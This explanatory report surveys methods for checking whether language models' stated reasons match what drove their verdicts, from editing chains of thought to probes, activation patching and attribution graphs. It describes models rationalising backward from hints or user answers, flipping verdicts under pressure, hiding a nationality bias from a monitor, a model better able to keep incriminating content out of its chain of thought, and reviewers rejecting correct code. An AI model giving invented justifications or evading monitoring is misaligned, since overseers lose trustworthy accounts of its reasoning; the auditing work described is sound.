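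A changed verdict is firmer evidence, but it shows only that the text had some influence. In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake clearly affected the answer, but the reasoning doesn't explain why the model chose that over 7.2%, which was correct and closer to 6%.

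Wording can also have an effect beyond its meaning. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, had a model continue "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and". It wrote "he learned the theory of relativity". When the researchers replaced Einstein with Lily, leaving no reason to expect relativity, the model was still more likely to write "relativity" after "he learned the theory of" than after the paraphrase "he studied the principle of". Across their examples, the original words multiplied LLaMA 2-7B's odds of giving the old answer by about nine on average.

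The effect may be mostly ordinary word association, since "the theory of" often precedes "relativity". The sample seems tiny, because every percentage in the results is a multiple of one-seventeenth. Even so, the result is a good reason to run a paraphrased version alongside any test that moves or edits reasoning.

### Right answers followed by broken reasoning

An explanation that follows the answer can go wrong while the answer stays right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, built a method called MATCHA to find such cases. The model gives its answer first and its step-by-step reasoning second. MATCHA inserts random word fragments into the question, equal to about a fifth of its length, then swaps some of them for fragments that should increase

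L = L_c − λL_a

Here L_c measures how far the word probabilities in the reasoning have moved from the original, L_a does the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for their lengths. The search therefore favours swaps that alter the reasoning but not the answer. One model rejects swaps that change the question's meaning, and another judges whether the new reasoning is wrong.

In one problem, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. MATCHA added nonsense, including "amps-bal and" before Jessica's name. A small DeepSeek model correctly answered 16, then counted Amps-bal as a fourth person with two balloons and got 18.

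Jiang and colleagues changed the wording of questions that five small models had answered correctly. The share of questions on which a model still gave the right answer but with wrong reasoning ranged from an average of 3.7% for Qwen 2.5-7B to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B. With a variant that alters the question's internal numerical representation instead of its words, the share reached 33.1% for the DeepSeek model on common-sense questions.

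The most common failure was often just a wrong answer. On multistep mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's results were:

| After the change | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 39.0% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 14.7% |
| Wrong answer | 46.3% |

About 27% of the answers that stayed right (14.7 out of 53.7) came with wrong reasoning. Random fragments, chosen without any search, produced right answers with wrong reasoning in 10.0% of cases, so most of the effect didn't depend on finding a special weakness. Anyone would notice "amps-bal", although Jiang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. It is also not unreasonable to take "amps-bal" for a name.

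The design also limits the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether answers depend causally on reasoning, but here the model answers first, so its answer can't depend on the explanation it writes afterward. Llama-3-8B got only 16.1% of these problems right when it had to answer immediately, so the results cover only the few problems it could solve without writing anything down. They show that a model's answer and its later explanation can fail separately, which is a reason for caution with tools that give a verdict before a reason.

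An auditor can adapt the idea without access to the model's internals. The auditor asks for the verdict first, renames a variable or adds a harmless comment, and asks again. If the verdict stays "vulnerable" while the stated flaw changes from duplicate names to a dangling pointer, at least one explanation doesn't describe a stable basis for the verdict. Repeated runs on the unaltered code show how often the stated flaw changes without an edit.

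### Whether an explanation supports its own verdict

The auditor can also put an explanation written after the verdict into a new prompt and see how it affects the new verdict. One version of this test edits the explanation to favour the other label, for example by replacing "nothing checks for duplicates" with "the loader rejects duplicates". If the new verdict is "safe", the model treats that reason as relevant. If the verdict stays the same, the reason may not affect the model's verdict, or the model may have looked at the code and rejected the edited claim.

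Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how much an unedited explanation supports the model's prediction. For a prediction a, a question q and an explanation e, their score is

ln [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − ln [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

A positive score means that the explanation raises the probability the model gives to its prediction. If the probability of "vulnerable" rises from 60% to 75%, the score is ln 3 − ln 1.5, or about 0.69. If the probability falls from 60% to 50%, the score is about −0.41, which means the explanation counts against the verdict it is supposed to justify.

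They applied this to three models, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the task of spotting fake hotel and product reviews. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations lacked this consistency. This can happen when a model uses the same evidence to support opposite answers. GPT-4, for example, cited a review's very positive language as a reason for calling the review genuine and, when explaining the opposite answer, as a reason for calling it fake.

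The measure may penalize confident models too heavily. Zhao and Daumé had already trained theirs to classify reviews well, and a model that starts at 99% has little room to rise. If it drops to 97% when given an explanation, perhaps only because the prompt has an unfamiliar format, the score is −1.12. An auditor could check for this by replacing the explanation with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

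Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer explanations with high scores. For each review, they generated 80 explanations and drew the preferred ones from the top tenth and the rejected ones from the bottom tenth. Consistency improved by 43.1% to 292.3%. To estimate faithfulness, they trained a second model on the explanations and tested how well it could predict the first model's answers to new questions. This measure improved by only 1.5% to 9.7%.

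The difference in size is unsurprising because consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness. An explanation can fully support a verdict and still omit the line about the author that led the model to it. Training for consistency could teach a model to argue more persuasively for whatever verdict it has reached. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead. Dhaini and colleagues ranked explanations with two recent measures and found that the explanations ranked most faithful could differ substantially between the two.

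Citations have the same weakness. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, 2025). A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that also names Berlin. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Some systems write the whole answer before they look for sources, so their citations can't be faithful.

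A reader who checks such a citation will find nothing wrong, but may mistakenly assume that the answer would change if the document did. The auditor can test this by replacing "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the retrieved document. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the document was not the basis for the answer. Deleting the document is less informative, because a model that had used it could still answer from memory.

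### Moving the reasoning to the neutral prompt

When context has flipped a verdict, the context may have worked through the written reasoning or around it. The auditor can separate the two routes by transplanting the reasoning. For the code that GPT 5.2 flagged only when a security engineer was the author, the steps would be:

1. Collect several chains of thought written under the neutral prompt and several written under the prompt with the engineer.
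2. Delete any sentence that states the verdict, since the model could simply copy it, and any mention of the author.
3. Place each chain under the prompt it came from and under the other prompt, as if the model had just written it.
4. Ask for the verdict immediately, without further reasoning.

The table shows two invented results, as the share of runs in which the model flags the code.

| What the verdict follows | Neutral prompt, neutral reasoning | Neutral prompt, engineer reasoning | Engineer prompt, neutral reasoning | Engineer prompt, engineer reasoning |
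|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | 20% | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| The prompt | 20% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

In the top row, the transplanted reasoning accounts for 55 of the 60 points on its own. The engineer line changed the model's reasoning, which then changed the verdict. If that reasoning misreads a pointer, the explanation is probably a sincere mistake. In the bottom row, the engineer line changes the verdict whatever the reasoning contains, so a complaint about a pointer is probably an invented justification.

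The second pattern does seem to occur. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when users kept objecting to correct answers, models sometimes switched to wrong ones while their chain of thought stayed factually correct throughout. But a wrong answer can also follow correct reasoning without any pressure. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, which used logic problems with unfamiliar names for the operators, all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at one level of difficulty followed correct reasoning. The auditor therefore needs to know how often this happens under the neutral prompt before attributing the mismatch to the context.

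Deleting mentions of the author can remove a step that the rest of the argument needs, so the unedited chains are worth running too. The auditor should also transplant a paraphrase of each chain. If only the original wording moves the verdict, the effect may resemble the one that Huang and colleagues found, and the stated reasons did not produce it. Even if the paraphrase moves the verdict equally well, the test shows only that the text can produce the verdict. A persuasive argument might have that effect on any model, including one that would never have written it.

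### Computation that leaves no text

These tests change only what the model has written, but a language model also computes as it passes each word fragment through its layers. For a short function, that computation may be enough to reach a verdict. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models are becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives this as one reason why the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought.

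OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, drew attention to the problem because it uses a technique called recurrent depth. The model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without producing any text between passes (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*). This makes a model of a given size more capable, and studies have found that it can match standard designs with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

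People disagree about how much reasoning a model hides when it repeats its layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, says the repetition doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A small open model called Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice, so it works much like a 44-layer model, and any larger model also does more computing per word. The plausible risk is that a model with more passes needs to write fewer steps. In response to the first reports, Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

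Astra's chain of thought is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary reviews. But it does make OpenAI's March finding that reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought less reassuring.

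As models do more reasoning without writing it down, an auditor should expect more verdicts to stay the same when the written reasoning is cut or has mistakes inserted, and those results will not show what the verdicts depended on. Results for one model may also not hold for its successor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information on how much reasoning their models' designs allow outside the chain of thought. An auditor could use that information to judge, before running the tests, how informative an unchanged verdict is likely to be.

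## Looking inside the model for the basis of a verdict

An auditor with access to a model's internals can study how it computed a verdict even if it wrote down no reasoning. A language model turns each word fragment of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates every list using the lists for earlier fragments. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these numbers activations. A model with 40 layers that reads 300 word fragments computes 12,000 lists before it writes the first word of its verdict.

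Nothing in these lists has a label such as "missing length check" or "senior author", so researchers interpret them indirectly. They use three methods to answer different questions about a piece of information, such as the author's job title.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Probe | Is the information present in the activations? |
| Patching | Does it affect the verdict? |
| Attribution graph | By what route does it affect the verdict? |

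### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The auditor labels activations from many reviews, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect answers that a hint had changed. They ran the hint test on three small open models, pointing the hint at each option in turn. When a model chose the hinted option, they labelled the answer "motivated" if it had chosen a different option without the hint and "aligned" if it had chosen the same one. For two of the three types of hint, they excluded answers whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert". They tested the probes on questions that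 were not used in training.

The probes detected motivated answers with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 using only the activations from just before the model began to reason. These probes separated motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the hint, the whole chain of thought and the answer. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger model might also detect more motivated answers from the text.

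Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though the reasoning never mentions it.

A probe can also score well by learning a cue that accompanies the label. Hints that change an answer mostly point to wrong options, while hints that match the model's own answer mostly point to right ones. A probe might therefore detect only that the hinted option is wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that on one set of questions, a rule that predicted the hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option reached an AUC of 0.82 without using any information from inside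 the model.

Denamganaï trained probes on two models that answered without written reasoning. The AUCs on two sets of questions were 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma-3-12B. The more informative result comes from questions the model got wrong even without a hint. Every hint on those questions pointed to a wrong option, so the shortcut was useless, but the Qwen probe still scored 0.84 on one set. The probe had probably found more than the shortcut, but its accuracy is uncertain because there were few such questions (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96).

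A code auditor would face a similar problem. A probe trained to distinguish verdicts flipped by an author line from those that weren't might instead learn to recognise difficult code, because context changes close decisions more easily. The auditor should therefore balance the two groups for difficulty and test the probe on new code and new wordings of the context. It also helps to give the same task to a classifier that sees only the text. If the classifier does equally well, the probe has revealed nothing that required looking inside the model.

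### From presence to influence

Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* shows how to test for influence as well as presence, by reading models' answers in advance and then changing them. For each of five models and four yes-or-no tasks, the probe was the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and those before "no" answers. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 on most tasks but was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This fits the idea that the models were still working out those answers as they wrote.

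The researchers then added a multiple of the same difference to the activations while the model was writing, which pushed it towards the opposite answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the first. A strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half its answers on a yes-or-no task. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random one in every case, especially in the larger models. In one example, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi accepted it after the push, with the explanation that Messi is a basketball player.

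When models were asked to spot anachronisms, the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, with AUCs of at least 0.988. But every model changed more than half of the answers tested when its reasoning was replaced with a misleading version. An auditor who can predict a verdict before the model reasons therefore shouldn't conclude that the written reasoning couldn't have changed it.

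### Patching

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the verdict moves. Suppose an open-weight reviewer calls the code that crashes on duplicate names safe when the author is "a developer on our team" and vulnerable when the author is a security engineer. The first prompt is the neutral run and the second is the pressured one. The auditor would follow these steps:

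1. Word the two contexts so that they contain the same number of word fragments. Every position in one prompt then lines up with the same position in the other.
2. Run both prompts and record L, the model's score for "vulnerable" minus its score for "safe". These are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
3. Save the activations from the neutral run at one layer.
4. Run the pressured prompt again, but at that layer overwrite the activations at chosen positions, such as the words about the author, with the saved ones. Let the later layers continue as usual and record L again.
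5. Calculate how much of the neutral result the patch restored.

restored share = (L patched − L pressured) / (L neutral − L pressured)

The table gives invented results for one layer. The probabilities assume that "vulnerable" and "safe" are the only possible verdicts.

| Run | L | Probability of "vulnerable" | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1.2 | 23% | 100% by definition |
| Pressured | +0.8 | 69% | 0% by definition |
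| Pressured, patched at the context words | −0.9 | 29% | 85% |
| Pressured, patched at the flawed line | +0.5 | 62% | 15% |

For the context words, the calculation is (−0.9 − 0.8) / (−1.2 − 0.8) = −1.7 / −2.0, or 85%. For the flawed line, it is (0.5 − 0.8) / −2.0, or 15%. The two shares add up to 100% here, but they don't have to. If the same information is stored in two places, patching either one alone may restore very little.

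The result shows that, at this layer, most of the difference between the two verdicts still depends on what the model has stored at the words about the author. It doesn't show that the model ignored the code, because later layers can carry information from those words to the flawed line and change how the model processes it. The patch would undo that effect too. Patching the context words at the start of the computation is the same as swapping the prompts, so it restores 100% of the difference however the context affects the verdict.

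Repeating the patch at later layers helps to show how the context affected the verdict. If, ten layers later, patching the context words restores only 20% and patching the flawed line restores 65%, the context probably worked by changing how the model read that line. If the restored share instead moves directly from the context words to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict, the context probably bypassed the line. For a stricter test, the auditor patches the context words at the original layer but holds the flawed line at its pressured values in every later layer. If the restored share drops from 85% to 20%, most of the effect went through the flawed line.

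Even if the context affects the verdict through the flawed line, the model could still be misreading that line, so the auditor should repeat the patching on the repaired version of the code. If the context changes the model's reading of the repaired line just as much, it probably didn't help the model recognise the flaw.

The order of the prompt also matters, because in most language models a word's activations depend only on that word and the words before it. If the author line comes after the code, the activations for the code are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect. If the verdict still changes with this order, the context must have affected how the model used the code after processing it.

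Patching mixes two runs in a way the model never would by itself, and the mixing alone might affect the verdict. An auditor can check for this by patching positions that shouldn't matter, and by patching in the other direction, from the pressured run into the neutral one.

Results from one model may not apply to another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted interpretable components from the activations of two models solving mathematics problems. They copied a few components from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This made the answer significantly more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

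### Attribution graphs and a cosine

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led from a particular prompt to a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build one in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing parts of the model with more interpretable parts trained to approximate them. The new parts break the activations into features, patterns that researchers can often label, such as "the number 4". The graph shows how strongly each feature influences later ones.

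*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, checked a user's arithmetic. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku, which had no calculator, wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

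The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the user's 4 had contributed to the 0.8. Haiku had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this "fake reasoning" and presents the case as a proof of concept for detecting it.

Tests that edit the written reasoning could easily miss this. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku would probably answer 3, so the step would appear to have determined the answer. The step did affect the answer, but Haiku had worked backward from that answer to get the 0.8.

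The same comparison could distinguish an invented justification from a sincere mistake in a code review. If the model complained about a dangling pointer because it misread the code, the graph should show a path from the lines with the pointer to the complaint and then to the verdict. If the model invented the complaint, the path should run from the author's credentials to the verdict and then to the choice of complaint. Nobody can draw this graph for GPT 5.2 without OpenAI's help.

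The method has serious limits. The replacement parts only approximate the model, so researchers have to confirm important steps by intervening in the original model. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cosine case shows that a model can construct its reasoning backwards from a suggested answer, but not how often this happens.

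### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. It learns from questions with known answers, such as what hidden instructions the other model had received.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a model's activations into words without needing known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

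Editing a text description of a model's activations can test whether it describes something that affects the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time.

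The texts also contain false statements about what the model has read. The false details usually fit the theme, such as the wrong king from the right dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that training does not make them less frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

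An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Denamganaï points out that the two copies could consistently swap the meanings of words, which would mislead a human reader without making the reconstruction less accurate. In practice, lost detail seems to be a bigger problem than a private code of this kind. In tests on real conversations, a language model that read the descriptions could usually tell which conversation they came from. But it was not much better than guessing at choosing between a true account of the conversation and versions with one or two details changed, a task it almost always got right when given the transcript.

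The hint experiment tested whether the hint caused the answer, which a transcript can't settle. The probes had found some of this information in the activations, but none of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, although Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text" and didn't ask about the hint. All the texts came from a single position, just before the answer, and the hint might have been easier to find at other positions.

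If a readout of a code reviewer's activations doesn't mention the author, this is weak evidence that the author had no influence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training. An oracle's answers also come without a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate it, using models trained to keep a secret word. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the most accurate answers and the most informative confidence estimates. An auditor of code reviews could offer "the author's job title" and "the missing check" as candidates instead of asking an open question.

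### Highlighting the words that mattered

A highlight explanation is meant to mark the input words that contributed most to an answer. Developers may find it more convenient than a probe, but it can mark the wrong words.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested highlight explanations in cases where they knew which source a model had used. They gave five open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage, for example, placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, so a model that answered "Ankara" must have taken this from the passage. In other tests, a second passage gave a different false location, such as Calgary, so the answer showed which passage the model had used.

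They compared four ways of choosing the words to highlight:

- Ablation blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the score for the answer falls.
- Integrated gradients estimate how sensitive the answer is to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to complete.
- Attention uses the weights with which one part of the model's last layer draws on each word.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, first finds the part of the model that most favours the given answer over its rival, then uses that part's attention weights.

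With one contradictory passage, ablation's importance scores for the top five words typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. MechLight removed about 17%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two passages, MechLight was best at showing which one the model had used, but it removed only about 25% of the uncertainty. MechLight has an advantage because it chooses which part of the model to examine based on the model's answer.

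When the passages were long, all four methods were biased by position. Ablation and gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one, even when the researchers swapped the passages. If an auditor used only one method, their conclusion about whether an author line mattered might therefore depend on where the line was in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues read 200 failures, 50 from each of four datasets, in which a model copied its answer directly from the passage but the answer was not among the five most highlighted words. In short passages, the highlights often fell on punctuation or on words such as "The". In long ones, they often marked names and descriptions near the answer but not the answer itself. Some highlights concentrated on question words such as "What" or "Who". Because the researchers selected only failures, these cases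 don't show how often highlights go wrong.

Code review would probably be harder, because the models in these tests only had to copy a word. Sun (2026), whose thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the tests, points out that scores for individual words can't show how words work together. In the memcached function, highlighting both the strncpy limit and the field it read from would show a developer where to look, but not whether the model had compared them.

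### Labels for a model's true reasons

To train or test a detector of false explanations, an auditor needs examples in which the model's real reason is known. For hints and author lines, comparing runs with and without the context shows whether it changed the verdict, but not why. The context might have made the model read the code more closely or lowered its threshold for objecting, and both cases would get the same label.

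*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem for deception. It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because doing so requires knowing a model's beliefs and goals. It is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is more like that of an opossum, which misleads a predator by instinctively playing dead, or that of a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

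Smith and colleagues discuss a case similar to that of a reviewer with a hidden reason. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide the real basis for its summaries, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but would want further investigation.

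They also consider taking labels from the chain of thought, which they think is reasonable for current models but may not be for future ones. This is circular in an audit of explanations, because it assumes that the written reasons are the real ones.

An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by making narrower, testable claims, such as that the activations contain information about whether the author line changed the verdict, or that patching the author line restores most of the neutral score. To claim that the model knew there was no flaw and invented one, the auditor would need evidence about the model's beliefs, which none of these methods provides directly.

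### Access to the weights

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, usually including its weights, which a commercial service that returns only text does not provide. An auditor could apply them to the five models with downloadable weights in the code-review experiment, but not to GPT 5.2, which produced the dangling-pointer complaint. Testing an open model instead would not establish the basis for GPT 5.2's complaint, because context can affect different items in different models.

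For small open models, finding ready-made tools is a bigger obstacle than cost. Denamganaï ran all of the experiments on a single AMD graphics processor, but someone has to train a separate readout for each model. An activation oracle, for example, was available for Gemma-3-12B but not for Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor of a commercial reviewer would have to ask the provider to run the tests or grant access, and should agree on the prompts, layers and controls before seeing any results.

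## Designing a review whose reasons can be checked

A team that can't look inside its reviewing model can still set up the review so that context has less influence and the stated reasons are easier to check. This usually requires extra model calls or produces more false alarms, and it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Judging the item before seeing its history

The simplest way to stop an author line from changing a verdict is to leave the line out. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the descriptions attached to code changes can lead reviewing models to miss vulnerabilities, and that removing the descriptions let the models detect all the relevant vulnerabilities they had missed.

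Telling a model to ignore or distrust the context does not work reliably. Liu and Gao reworded a tool's assurances as claims for the model to verify. Of the four strategies they compared, this one did best on the comparison functions, where it raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Shah and colleagues' warning about incomplete records had a different drawback, because it brought back false alarms.

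*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for academic peer review that starts from a paper's code, points out that usernames, commit histories and file paths can reveal an author's identity even after the name is deleted. It suggests re-running some reviews with invented author details to measure how much the model still responds to them. Sometimes the work itself reveals the author. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found that models could use a paper's title and abstract alone to narrow down which of five experts wrote it.

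When context is worth having, such as a scan result, the team can first ask the model for a verdict and reason without it, save both, then reveal the context and ask again. For the code that crashes on duplicate names, the team would have recorded "safe" at first and "vulnerable" after the model learned about the security engineer. A developer would then know that the verdict changed after the model saw the context, even if the final explanation didn't mention that context.

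Liu and Gao tested this order with tool notes. It was the only strategy that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points, but it recovered only about 5 points of the accuracy lost to false assurances. Its main benefit is therefore the record of the change in verdict, which requires a second request for every item.

### Asking for evidence before a verdict

In their code-smell study, Fahad and colleagues found flip rates of 40% to 72% when the prompt included an insistent claim that the code was clean. Their remedy was a prompt that first labels the user's remark an unverified claim. The model then works through a checklist of signs of the smell, such as a class with too many responsibilities. A fixed rule turns the findings into a verdict: no signs means no smell, one or two weak signs mean a minor smell, and two or more clear signs mean a major one.

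Flip rates fell to between 12% and 27% for three of the code smells. For "data class", a class that mostly stores data, they stayed between 41% and 47%. Because the prompt combines a warning, a checklist and a rule, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Stability alone isn't an improvement, since a model that always answered "none" would never flip. But the prompt also restored some of the ability to tell code with smells from code without them, which the misleading prompts had suppressed. When told that the code had passed static analysis, Llama found no cases of feature envy. With the evidence-first prompt, it found 59% of the cases, and 74% of its flags were correct. About 18% of the snippets contained a smell, so random flagging would have been right about that often.

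On data classes, however, Qwen's recall rose from 2% to 35% while its precision stayed at 18%, so it had started flagging again but no more accurately than chance.

The paper doesn't show whether the evidence-first prompt works better than a neutral one, because it gives no precision or recall for the neutral prompt. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. Qwen flagged 127 of 175 snippets for feature envy under the neutral prompt, but its precision and recall under the evidence-first prompt imply only about 35 flags. At least half the verdicts should therefore have changed, yet the reported flip rate is 20%. The measures may come from different samples or comparisons.

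Fahad and colleagues also report that words about code structure rose to 92–100% of the words they classified in the explanations. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because under one of the misleading prompts Qwen's explanations about feature envy were already 99% structural, although it detected no cases. Asking for a line number or quotation makes a reason quicker to check, but as with the clinical notes, a model can quote the right sentence without recognising the error in it.

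Asking a model for reasons can also make it reject correct work more often. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met their specifications. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no. It rejected 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and about 88% when it had to explain and repair any program it rejected. With the yes-or-no question alone, it had missed under 4% of the buggy programs, so there were few more bugs to catch.

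The effect varied by model, and on another set, asking for an explanation made Mistral Small reject slightly fewer correct programs. Across the models, nearly half of the mistaken rejections were based on a broad claim that the algorithm was wrong, and another 14% on a requirement that the specification didn't contain.

### Reasons that a developer can run

A developer can ask the reviewer for an input that makes the code fail. In an example from Jin and Chen, a function should count the digits of a number, but its loop runs until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The model gave the input 12345 and explained that the loop would stop at 12, before counting every digit. Jin and Chen classify this as a misdiagnosis because the model described the bug as missing logic rather than a wrong value. But a developer who ran the code on 12345 would find the fault immediately.

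Running the model's examples would also expose a mistake in its claim that 11223305 had the same problem. If the loop removes one digit at a time, as such functions usually do, that number never becomes 12 and the loop never ends.

A proposed repair offers another test. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the model's repair on the same tests, including extra ones written by GPT-4o:

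- If both pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to "correct".
- If only the original passes, the repair broke something and the filter also changes the verdict to "correct".
- If only the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts, after which an unresolved rejection stands.

On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly, because some of them passed the tests.

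Much of this gain probably came from the tests, since a team that already has good tests could run them on the original. A failing input from the model is more useful where the tests have a gap. For the code with duplicate names, the model would have to supply a file containing two identical names. GPT 5.2 could not have supplied a file that triggered the dangling pointer it reported, because the code has no dangling pointer.

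This requirement would also exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as those that depend on timing. Citations and clinical notes can't be run, but the reviewer can name a checkable fact, such as the document that replaced the one cited. In each case, a successful check shows that the reason is true, but not that the reason produced the verdict.

### Steps that declare what they depend on

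Lu and colleagues trained models to write reasoning in which every step cites the earlier steps it relies on. For the duplicate names, a model might write in step 1 that the loader reads names from a file, and in step 2 that nothing checks them for duplicates. In step 3 it would conclude, citing steps 1 and 2, that a duplicate will make the assertion fail. The steps form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops, so a conclusion can't support itself.

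The models first learned from 8,157 worked examples. They then practised on new attempts, with a two-part reward based on whether every line of reasoning reached a conclusion and whether DeepSeek-R1 judged that the conclusion matched the known answer.

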